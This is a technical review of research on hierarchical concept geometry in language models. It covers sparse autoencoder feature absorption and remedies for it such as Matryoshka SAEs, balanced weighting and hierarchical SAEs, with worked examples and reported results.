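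## Hierarchy in text statistics and model representations

An SAE can split or absorb concepts regardless of how the model represents them, so we can't tell from splitting or absorption whether the model's own representations form a tree. Researchers have looked for a tree without using a learned dictionary, in the vectors a model uses to choose its next token, the activations in its middle layers, and counts of which words occur near each other in text.

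### Parent and child vectors in the output layer

A language model stores a vector, called an unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of its final activation vector with every unembedding. A larger dot product means a more probable token.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept by the set of tokens that have it. "Dog" and "eagle" belong to the set for "animal", and the set for "mammal" is a subset of it. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to the final activation makes animal words more probable without changing their probabilities relative to one another. A vector that also made "dog" more probable relative to "eagle" would partly represent "mammal".

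Adding a vector v changes the log odds between two tokens by the dot product of v with the difference between their unembeddings. For two animal words this change must be zero, so every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector. From this, Park and colleagues prove that

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a component orthogonal to it. This means that v_mammal · v_animal equals the squared length of v_animal, so projecting the child's vector onto its parent's gives exactly the parent's vector. The difference between the vectors for two siblings, such as "bird" and "mammal", is also orthogonal to the parent's vector.

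They also prove that the vectors for k exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can give the categories any set of probabilities. Forming a simplex only requires that the k vectors don't fit into a flat space of fewer than k − 1 dimensions, just as three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. This is a much weaker property than forming a regular simplex, as exclusive features can in toy networks.

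Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the inner product. Park and colleagues first centre and whiten the unembeddings γ(y):

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Whitening rescales the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in all directions. Park and colleagues use the dot product in the rescaled space to estimate what they call the causal inner product. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently of each other, such as a word's language and its gender, are orthogonal.

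They tested the theory on the first-generation Gemma 2B, using the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in WordNet that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The projections of the other 30% onto that vector were close to the predicted value of 1, while those of random words were close to 0. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was also close to 0 throughout the hierarchy. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results for nouns.

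The orthogonality disappeared without whitening. SAEs measure reconstruction error in the unwhitened geometry, so this result doesn't justify the toy models' assumption that parent and child directions are orthogonal. Absorption doesn't depend on that assumption, however, since the δ proof also works for directions that overlap.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the direction from "plant" to "animal". This raises the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, and changes those of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06 on average. Individual pairs of mammal and reptile words shift by more than that, with a standard deviation of 1.22. These numbers depend only on the unembeddings and are the same for every input text, so they don't measure how the model uses the concepts in context.

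### Whether any group of words would do

Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in magnitude. Two critiques, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and its extended version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the reported geometry is therefore trivial. The critics ran the original code on emotion words and on five made-up categories of about 100 unrelated words each. Both produced similar right angles, and the made-up categories also formed simplices. Animal categories formed simplices even when the critics replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random ones.

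An example in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* explains how this can happen. Take six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Call the first three "bleggs" and call a alone a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members, then "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with "lant" is 1/3 and its squared length is also 1/3, so the equation for parent and child holds exactly for categories that mean nothing. (The critics add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives 1 and 3, so the equation fails.)

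In a reply below the first critique, one of the original researchers agreed that the early experiments had too few baselines and described the ones added since. The first baseline replaces each parent with a randomly chosen concept, which moves the cosine far from 0. This rules out the simplest version of the objection. High dimensions make unrelated vectors orthogonal, and subtracting one such vector from another of equal length leaves a difference whose cosine with the subtracted vector is −0.71, not 0. The theory instead requires the child's vector to contain its parent's.

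The second baseline shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, so that each concept kept its number of words but got arbitrary vectors. The parent vector was still orthogonal to the difference between the child and parent vectors, as with the bleggs, because the child's words were a subset of the parent's. Park and colleagues then estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the concept's words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine fell to around −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed near 0 with the real ones.

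A rough calculation with averages of unrelated vectors gives −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.16 for a child with a quarter of them, close to the shuffled result. The real vectors give a different result because the words in a WordNet category share a component that hardly depends on which words are sampled. The shuffled test is therefore good evidence that the categories are real in Gemma's unembeddings and that children share their parents' component, but it doesn't show that the model treats hierarchy in any special way.

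The simplex result has no comparable defence, because almost any small set of vectors in 2,048 dimensions forms a simplex. A commenter who repeated the test with random Gemma tokens also found simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is expected because the average of N unrelated vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while a shared component does not. The corners' distance from the centre is therefore more informative than the simplex shape.

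The two sides also disagreed about "joy" and "sadness". The critics expected these opposites to point in opposite directions but found them nearly orthogonal. The original researchers answered that some contexts make both words more likely, so the two needn't be anticorrelated under the causal inner product.

### Parent concepts inside the network

The whitening method works only at the output layer and only for single-token words. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth". Their data cover locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Some of the relations are "part of" rather than "is a", but they are nested in the same way, since whatever is in Japan is also in Asia.

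Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model a text such as "Tokyo is part of" and find the linear map that best approximates how its activation at "Tokyo" affects its later activation at "Japan". Average this map over many examples.
2. Invert the map approximately, keeping only its strongest components, to turn each parent's later activation into a direction among the children's earlier activations.
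3. For a new child, predict the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's activation.

The researchers tested the maps on branches left out of training. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They used only examples that the model could answer correctly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the right parent 75% of the time, compared with 55% for a standard linear classifier. Across the four models, accuracy was 74–84% but fell below 2% when they shuffled the parent labels within each domain and level.

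They then edited the activations by subtracting the direction of the true parent and adding the direction of a different parent. An edit succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. This worked 56% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.14% of the time with random directions of the same size. The success rate ranged from 75% for organisations in Llama 3.2 3B to 12% for organisms in Qwen3 14B, although the parent was readable in 80% of those Qwen examples. A parent concept can thus be easy to read from an activation even if editing the activation along the same direction has little effect.

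The useful directions also differed between domains. A map trained on one domain often identified parents in another, but edits made with it succeeded much less often. The models therefore don't seem to have one general direction for moving up a hierarchy.

The most interesting test changed only the direct parent and then asked about higher ancestors. If Tokyo moves from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and in Asia. If it moves to France, the region and continent should change too. The table gives success rates for locations in Llama 3.1 8B:

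| What the edit should change | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.42 changed | 0.85 kept | 0.85 kept |
| Country and region | 0.32 changed | 0.55 changed | 0.85 kept |
| All three | 0.30 changed | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |

An edit too weak to change anything would also keep the region and continent, so the rates of change are more informative than the rates of preservation. In the last row, the continent changed about twice as often as the country, although the edit used only the directions for the two countries. This makes it unlikely that the change spreads upwards one level at a time, and Sakata and colleagues don't claim that it does. A simpler explanation is that the direction for "France" already contains much of the direction for "Europe", as it would if each child's vector included its parent's. The success of the edits varied with the domain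 and the model.

### Deriving the tree from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that ordinary text statistics are enough to produce this kind of geometry. Their theory concerns word2vec, an early method that gives each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. Compare the pair with chance by computing M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)). This is 0 for a chance rate, positive for a higher one, and always between −2 and 2.
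2. Word2vec approximately finds vectors whose dot products reproduce M. With d dimensions, it keeps the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that M only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor.) Each word's coordinate is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.
3. Assume that M_ij depends only on the number of steps between the two words in the tree, and falls as that number grows.
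4. In a symmetric binary tree, swapping the two branches below any word then leaves M unchanged. One can therefore choose eigenvectors of two kinds. Some give all words at the same level the same value, and the others contrast the two branches below one word.
5. The largest eigenvalue for a contrast high in the tree is at least as large as that for a contrast further down, because the matrix describing the smaller subtree is a block of the one describing the larger subtree. The leading directions therefore separate broad categories before fine ones.

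A matrix of four words can show this. Flower and tree are kinds of plant, and bird and fish are kinds of animal. Siblings are two steps apart, and words from different branches are four. The values below come from 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps), the curve Nava and Wyart fitted to Wikipedia.

| | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
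| Bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| Fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

The eigenvectors, before scaling to length 1, are:

| Entries for flower, tree, bird, fish | Eigenvalue | What the direction separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.16 | Nothing |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2.11 | Plants from animals |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1.80 | Flower from tree |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1.80 | Bird from fish |

With only two dimensions, flower and tree get the same vector, (0.74, 0.73), and bird and fish share (0.74, −0.73), so the embedding distinguishes plants from animals but nothing finer. Two more dimensions separate flower from tree and bird from fish. If the matrix also includes "plant", "animal" and "organism", the broad contrast becomes much stronger, with an eigenvalue of 2.71 compared with 1.80 for each finer contrast.

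Nava and Wyart tested this on many 15-word trees from WordNet. The leading directions of word2vec vectors built from Wikipedia matched the theory much better than they did after shuffling the words, and so did those of Gemma 2B's unembeddings, with or without whitening. Vectors built from the fitted curve alone also reproduced the near-orthogonality that Park and colleagues found. Word counts could therefore explain that result without any mechanism specific to hierarchy. The theory doesn't cover how a transformer such as Gemma learns, so the match can't prove that Gemma's geometry came from these counts.

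Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had earlier reached a similar conclusion about learning from tree-structured data. *Learning hierarchical categories in deep neural networks* (2013) and *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019) study linear networks that learn to predict the properties of items. These networks learn the difference between plants and animals before the difference between birds and fish, because the broader difference accounts for more of the variation in the properties. The distinctions are ordered here by when the network learns them, whereas in word2vec they are ordered by eigenvalue size. Nava and Wyart note that the earlier theory also assumes the items and their properties are given, while word vectors are learned from text alone.

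### Word counts and nested features

Tree-shaped word counts are much weaker than nesting. The fitted curve can be converted back into how often two words occur together relative to chance, which is (2 + M)/(2 − M):

| Steps apart | Example | Rate relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bird and animal | 1.80 |
| 2 | Bird and fish | 1.18 |
| 4 | Bird and flower | 1.01 |

These values are for an average pair at each distance. A word and its parent occur near each other 1.8 times as often as chance. For nested features, the factor is one divided by the parent's rate, so it's 4 for a parent present on 25% of inputs and 100 for one present on 1%. The factors differ because people write about birds without using the word "animal". A model may still represent the concept "animal" when it reads "bird", but word counts can't show that. Sakata and colleagues provide better evidence here because they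 read the parent from the child's activation.

The siblings "bird" and "fish" occur together slightly more often than chance, whereas SynthSAEBench makes siblings mutually exclusive. Both patterns can occur in a language model, because whether siblings are exclusive depends on what counts as one input. An activation that represents only the current word will resemble the benchmark's trees more closely than an activation that also carries information about the passage.

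Counting which SAE latents fire together would test the dependence between features more directly, but few such counts exist. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that latents that tend to fire together also lie closer together than they would if their directions were random. Any positive correlation could produce this pattern, even between features that are not parent and child. The search for nested pairs among Gemma latents, described earlier, came closer to testing for hierarchy, but it misses fully absorbed pairs. Counting with linear probes would avoid this problem but would require labels for every concept.

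### Where language is not a tree

WordNet isn't a tree, because a concept can have several parents. Park and colleagues used one parent for each such concept. Nava and Wyart kept the parent that put the concept deepest in the hierarchy, and left out words too ambiguous to assign one meaning. Sakata and colleagues included only hierarchies in which each concept has a single parent. These three studies show that models reflect tree structure where researchers have selected or imposed it, but they can't show how much of language fits a tree.

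A token often has several parent features. "Short" starts with S, ends with T and is often an adjective. The first two are strict parents because they always hold, and neither implies the other. The L1 penalty still encourages absorption, since a "short" latent can carry both parent directions at once. If the token and its two parents have equal strength and orthogonal directions, absorption lowers the penalty by as much as in a chain of three nested features. Absorption therefore depends on implication between features, not on whether they form a tree.

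Other attributes cut across categories without implying them. Gender, for example, divides both the royal pair, king and queen, and the non-royal pair, man and woman. Suppose these four words have the same matrix as flower, tree, bird and fish, except that the entries for king with man and queen with woman rise from 0.014 to 0.1. The direction that separates royal words from the others still has the largest eigenvalue, 2.02, but the two fine directions no longer have equal eigenvalues. One, with eigenvalue 1.89, separates male words from female words in both pairs. The other, with eigenvalue 1.72, contrasts king and woman with queen and man. In a strict hierarchy, the difference between flower and tree has no connection with the difference between bird and fish.

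Such attributes produce the analogy in which king − man + woman is close to queen. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, credit the derivation to Korchinski and colleagues (2025) and extend the approach to continuous attributes. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so the same eigenvector calculation places the months on a circle. It also places years along a curve and lets a linear readout recover the positions of cities.

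In a tree, all twelve months would be interchangeable children of "month", so the tree would not show that January is closer to February than to July. The circle of months remained at moderate embedding sizes even after the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, because many other words also vary with the season.

A concept's position inside a model changes with context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared activations for about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with those in prompts about aspects such as a word's sensory properties or typical situations. Each word moved in its own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation. The pattern of movements was similar across models. Hu and colleagues also report that co-occurrence statistics don't fully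 explain the similarity between models' concept representations. This doesn't contradict Nava and Wyart's derivation, because Hu and colleagues didn't test hierarchies, but it suggests that co-occurrence statistics explain only part of how models arrange concepts in context.

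## Matryoshka dictionaries as a test of the explanation

If sparsity makes wide dictionaries absorb parent features, then a training loss that penalizes absorption should keep parent latents whole, even at the same width and L0. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy for absorption and splitting, but comparing them with ordinary SAEs also tests this explanation of the cause.

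### The nested loss

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, but its latents have a fixed order. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

loss = Σ ‖a − âₘ‖²

The sum runs over a list of sizes m, the largest of which is the full dictionary, and âₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. The formula omits an auxiliary term that keeps latents from dying. If training uses an L1 penalty, the term for each size includes that penalty on its first m latents. The encoder computes each activation only once, so a parent latent can't be active in the small dictionary and inactive in the large one.

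Take the orthogonal parent and child from the δ proof, both at strength 1. Suppose that the small dictionary contains only the parent latent and the large one contains both. On an input with both features, the squared errors are:

| Dictionary | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Small (parent latent only) | 1 | 2 |
| Large (both latents) | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the second row, where absorption saves an active latent without increasing the error. The nested loss also includes the first row, where absorption doubles the error because the small dictionary already lacks the child and now loses the parent too.

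The Matryoshka loss also penalizes partial absorption. If the parent latent fires at 1 − δ on a child input, the small dictionary's error rises by δ², while the L1 penalty falls by 2λδ (λδ at each size). Among the dictionaries in the proof, the loss is therefore lowest at δ = λ. With the toy model's penalty of λ = 0.00003, this means almost no absorption, whereas an ordinary SAE's loss is lowest at full absorption (δ = 1).

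This protection depends on the order of the latents. If parent and child latents belong to the same level, every dictionary that contains one also contains the other, so the nested loss does not discourage absorption. If the child latent comes first, the nested loss favours absorption, because the small dictionary lacks the parent latent and can reconstruct child inputs only if the child latent includes the parent direction.

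Which latent comes first depends roughly on how much error each one removes. For a parent of strength a and a child of strength b, a parent latent removes P(parent) · a². A latent for the combined direction that fires only on child inputs removes P(child) · (a² + b²). If the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the combined latent removes more when the child is over twice as strong as the parent. In the "short" latent, everything other than the letter was about eight times as strong as the letter. By this rough rule, a word with the same ratio would come before its letter if it made up more than 1 in 65 of the letter's tokens.

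### The toy tree

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on a tree of 20 binary features in a 20-dimensional space. When a parent occurs, each child occurs with a set probability, and a child never occurs without its parent. Some parents have mutually exclusive children. An always-present root connects the tree but doesn't count as a feature. The exclusive children make this a demanding test, because a parent's latent can stop firing for all of them without the parent direction appearing twice in a reconstruction.

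Both SAEs had 20 latents. Each training batch for the Matryoshka SAE used ten dictionary sizes, the full size and others drawn at random, with small sizes more likely. In the standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children's latents fired, and the decoder directions of parents and children were very similar. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing, and each decoder direction matched its feature with only small overlaps.

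The comparison may not completely isolate the effect of the nested loss, because the standard SAE may have lacked the automatic adjustment of the L1 penalty that Bussmann and colleagues list among the parts specific to the Matryoshka SAE. This adjustment moves the average number of active latents towards the true average number of active features, 1.23. An absorbing dictionary uses fewer latents than that, so the adjustment would weaken the penalty and discourage absorption even without the nested loss.

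### Results in language models

In a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent didn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had a general latent that still fired on both names, as well as a separate latent for each. So it didn't avoid absorption simply by leaving out the more specific latents.

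The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAEs had 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, starting at 2,048, and trained on 500 million tokens. Bussmann and colleagues compared them with six other designs from *SAEBench*, using the same data order and hyperparameters. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
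| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, and variance explained fell by two percentage points. Some loss is expected, since a dictionary that doesn't absorb needs more latents to describe the same input. At higher L0, the model predicted text about as well with either design when reconstructions replaced its activations. The Matryoshka dictionary took about 50% longer to train.

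Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can identify a labelled concept. On 35 classification tasks, including professions, sentiment and programming languages, Matryoshka SAEs outperformed BatchTopK at every L0 and all other designs at low L0. This matters because a low absorption score is uninformative if the dictionary barely represents the concept.

Matryoshka SAEs had their largest lead in concept erasure, where they beat every other design on two tests. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier that has learned a false association, such as one between nursing and being female, and measures how much switching off the latents for gender corrects it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether switching off one concept's latents harms only the classifier for that concept.

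These erasure results are weak evidence, however, because SCR and TPP are the two scores that failed Chanin's audit of SAEBench. When the test switched off many latents on synthetic data, SCR fell as the dictionaries got better. When Chanin repeated TPP on the same SAE with 50 latents switched off, the score varied by 23% of its average. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either score to evaluate SAEs.

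Better support comes from SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Their performance dropped at low L0, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think dead latents caused the drop, not the design itself.

Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers also know many of the relevant features. Bussmann and colleagues measured how well the latents matched features of the board and how well they could reconstruct it. Matryoshka SAEs performed about as well as the other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. The researchers point out that an L0 above 150 is a large share of the chess model's 512 dimensions. The tests don't measure absorption, so they don't contradict the Gemma result, but they suggest that nesting doesn't improve every dictionary.

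### Evidence about the cause

If the nested loss itself reduces absorption, weakening it should bring absorption back. Bussmann and colleagues trained several variants for 200 million tokens and compared them with the standard version, which has five equally weighted sizes:

| Change | Absorption | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight on small sizes | Worse | Better text prediction |
| Three sizes | Worse | Better text prediction |
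| Ten sizes | Slightly better | Worse text prediction and interpretability |
| Larger dictionaries can't influence earlier latents | Better at low L0 | Worse text prediction and sparse probing |

The first three rows are the most informative because absorption falls as the pressure on the small dictionaries grows, while the model, the width and the method of limiting active latents stay the same. So having many latents doesn't make absorption unavoidable, and the concept of a first letter must still be available as a single direction.

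But the intervention leaves the supposed cause, the limit on active latents, in place and adds a penalty for absorption. It therefore shows that the loss controls absorption, but not that sparsity encourages it. The evidence for sparsity's role comes from the δ proof and from the lower absorption rates at higher L0.

The result also doesn't rule out the account by Tang and colleagues, in which training gets stuck in a bad solution. Early latents contribute to several reconstruction errors at once, which could help them learn general concepts before narrower latents take over. Training could then avoid the bad solution, whether or not that solution has the lowest ordinary loss.

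The remaining absorption rate of 0.05 is also unexplained. It may come from parent and child latents that share a level, where the nested loss does not prevent absorption. Researchers could test this by comparing the absorption rate for pairs in the same level with the rate for pairs in different levels.

### Inner levels as narrow dictionaries

The explanation so far assumes that a small dictionary learns clean parent features. Soon after the method appeared, researchers discussing it online found that this assumption fails. In toy trees, each parent latent contained a little of its children, and each child latent contained a little of its siblings with a negative sign. The pattern remained when the loss included every possible size, and an ordinary SAE with a single latent learned a similar mixture, so random sizes did not cause it.

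This is hedging, since the small dictionary has no latents for the children, and it leads to the negative components in the child latents. Suppose a parent f₁ has two exclusive children, f₂ and f₃, and the parent latent has the decoder direction f₁ + 0.2f₂ + 0.2f₃. When f₂ is present, the latent for f₂ must add the missing 0.8f₂ and subtract the unwanted 0.2f₃, so its decoder direction becomes 0.8f₂ − 0.2f₃. When only the parent is present, no child latent fires to correct the parent latent's output, and a squared error of 0.08 remains.

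The participants disagreed about whether such mixing is a mistake. If each child occurs on 40% of the parent's inputs, those inputs form three clusters, and a latent pointing between them could reasonably represent all three. Others objected that a method should at least recover the true features in a toy model, where they are known.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues generalized the criticism, claiming that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. Their toy model has one parent feature, three child features and an inner level with a single latent. When they trained the inner level without influence from the full dictionary, the parent latent's encoder acquired positive components along all three children. When they removed the inner level's loss, the encoder acquired negative components, the usual sign of absorption. This comparison is cleaner than the 20-feature tree because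 only the weight of the inner level differed.

This tradeoff could also explain the last row of the table of variants. When larger dictionaries can't influence the inner levels, those levels can hedge more freely, which fits the lower absorption and worse probing results. However, Bussmann and colleagues didn't measure hedging.

Zhang and colleagues face the same problem when they argue that nested training reduces the penalty for parent-only coding. They have to assume that the first latent points exactly along the parent, because the average input from their generator also contains part of every child. They add that their prediction doesn't conflict with the reduced absorption that Bussmann and colleagues report, because parent-only coding is a different fault from absorption.

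### Rebalancing the levels

Hedging adds child components to a parent's encoder and absorption subtracts them, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel. Their balance Matryoshka SAE multiplies each level's loss by a weight βₘ. It reduces to an ordinary SAE when β is 0 for every inner level, and to a standard Matryoshka SAE when β is 1 for every level. In the toy model with three children, a weight of about 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect latents.

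A simplified calculation shows how the weight affects hedging in the decoder. Let a child occur on a share q of its parent's inputs, and suppose that the parent latent always fires at 1 when the parent is present. Its decoder direction is f₁ + cf₂, and the child's latent corrects the reconstruction whenever the child is present. The total error is lowest at

c = βq / (β + 1 − q)

| Weight on the inner level | c at q = 0.02 | c at q = 0.2 | c at q = 0.5 |
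|---|---|---|---|
| Inner level alone | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The full dictionary therefore resists hedging even at equal weights, because it can't correct inputs that contain only the parent. If the parent always occurs with one of its exclusive children, this resistance disappears, because some child latent can always make the correction.

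The table also shows why a single weight can't suit every child. Chanin and colleagues gave the three children rates of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, and found the best balance at about β = 0.17, but even there the parent latent hedged slightly towards the most common child and absorbed slightly into the rarest. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but leave this to future work.

They then trained balanced SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five levels from 128 to 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each inner level's weight was that of the next larger level times a constant multiplier. They trained ten SAEs for each multiplier. A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, and absorption stayed low. SCR results, however, were better with higher multipliers,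 and the researchers could not explain why.

Ten training runs per setting reduce the effect of chance, but they can't make TPP or SCR valid. The gains in probing and splitting are therefore more convincing. They support the idea that standard Matryoshka training puts somewhat too much weight on its inner levels, although none of these scores measures hedging directly.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that reducing the weight of small sizes brought absorption back, but the two reductions differ greatly. Bussmann and colleagues weighted each level by the number of latents it added. With their five standard sizes, this gives the innermost level about 6% of the outermost level's weight, compared with 32% at a multiplier of 0.75.

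### Gemma Scope 2

A major public release has since used nested training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs with up to a million latents for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the team used a version of the Matryoshka loss because earlier work had found that it helps reduce absorption.

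The release provides little new evidence for that effect. McDougall and colleagues report reconstruction, firing frequency and automated interpretability scores, but no absorption score. Their one analysis of the nested loss shows that earlier latents tend to fire more often, though not in strict order. This confirms that the loss affects the order of the latents, but a latent that fires often can still fail to fire on some inputs where it should. They list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting. In Google DeepMind's announcement, the team says it has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

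The SAEs were also trained with a penalty on latents that fire often, which could work against the nested loss. An aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, so no single latent could fire on all occurrences of a parent feature more common than that. The SAE would have to split the feature, absorb it into its children or leave part of it out.

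Later users still rely mainly on the 2025 results. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, cites Bussmann and colleagues for the claim that nested training reduces absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues more cautiously that Matryoshka SAEs still need further methods to reduce redundancy and make their latents' meanings more stable.

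## Dictionaries with an explicit tree

A Matryoshka SAE places general latents before specific ones, but it doesn't record which specific latent belongs under which general one. Other designs build those links into the dictionary, or use an encoder that suits nested concepts. If nesting is common in the data, these designs should beat a flat dictionary with the same number of active latents.

### A penalty shaped like a tree

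The idea is older than SAEs. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arranged the elements of a dictionary in a tree and allowed an element to be active only if all its ancestors are. They worked with sparse coding, which uses an optimiser instead of an encoder. In place of the L1 penalty they used

Ω = Σ w_g ‖α_g‖

The sum has one group g for each element, containing that element and all its descendants. α_g lists the activations in the group, w_g is a weight, and the norm is either the Euclidean length of the list or its largest absolute value. When the penalty sets a group to zero, it removes a whole subtree, so no child stays active without its parent.

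Take a tree with "dog" at the top and "corgi" and "greyhound" below it. With weights of 1 and the largest-value norm, the penalty is

max(|dog|, |corgi|, |greyhound|) + |corgi| + |greyhound|

| Elements active, each at 1 | L1 penalty | Tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Corgi | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and corgi | 2 | 2 |
| Corgi and greyhound | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

Once a child is active, activating its parent up to the same strength adds nothing to the tree penalty. The tree penalty therefore discourages absorption, whereas the L1 penalty encourages it. For an input with both "dog" and "corgi" at strength 1, full absorption leaves only the "corgi" element active, which lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41 but raises the tree penalty from 2 to 2.83. So absorption depends on penalizing parent and child as if they were unrelated, rather than on sparsity in general.

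The incentive is milder with the other norm, the length of the list. Absorbing half of the parent direction lowers the penalty only from 2.41 to 2.34.

Jenatton and colleagues tested the penalty on small patches of natural images by removing some of the pixels and using the dictionary to fill them in. Compared with a flat dictionary, the tree reduced the squared error by about 4% with half of the pixels missing and by about 9% with 90% missing. With 90% missing, the tree did better at all 13 dictionary sizes they compared.

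On text, the tree had no such advantage when Jenatton and colleagues used learned topics to sort messages from two online newsgroups; it performed about as well as the flat dictionary. A separate 13-topic tree, learned from conference papers, put common function words at the root and subfields such as neuroscience and optimisation further down. The text experiments also required non-negative activations, as SAEs do, and the researchers note that this constraint can break the rule that a topic is active only if its parent is.

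### A small dictionary under each latent

Muchane and colleagues build the rule into the architecture of an SAE instead. Their hierarchical SAE has an ordinary TopK SAE at the top level, and each top-level latent has a small SAE of its own, which runs only when that latent is active. The reconstruction is

â = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ sⱼ(Vⱼa))

The sum runs over the active top-level latents, where zⱼ is a latent's activation and dⱼ is its decoder direction. Vⱼ compresses the model's activation a to four or eight dimensions, the small SAE sⱼ reconstructs the compressed vector with a single active sublatent, and Uⱼ maps the result back. Sublatents of the same parent are therefore mutually exclusive. The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues found in the output layer.

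Activating the parent therefore lets one child activate without using another of the K places, which removes the reason to drop the parent. But this helps only when the child is a sublatent. If "short" and "starts with S" both become top-level latents, the cap still favors absorption between them.

Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The hierarchical SAEs reconstructed activations better than flat TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. One with 64 sublatents per parent matched the reconstruction of a flat SAE that needed four times as much computation. The hierarchical SAEs also showed less absorption on the first-letter test, and their absorption rose more slowly with width.

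In another test, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token across languages. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and about 3.1 in the flat SAE. The hierarchical SAE had more shared latents for all six language pairs. A flat dictionary often has separate latents for, say, an English and a French full stop, even though the model represents them similarly.

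The better reconstruction is weak evidence for a tree. With 32 top-level latents active, up to 32 sublatents can be active too, so the hierarchical SAE can use up to twice as many active units per input. A flat SAE with a cap of 64 would be a fairer comparison. The lower absorption may also come from the training loss, which includes the reconstruction error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1. This is a two-level version of the Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption without an explicit tree. The researchers ablated two other terms of the loss, but not this one.

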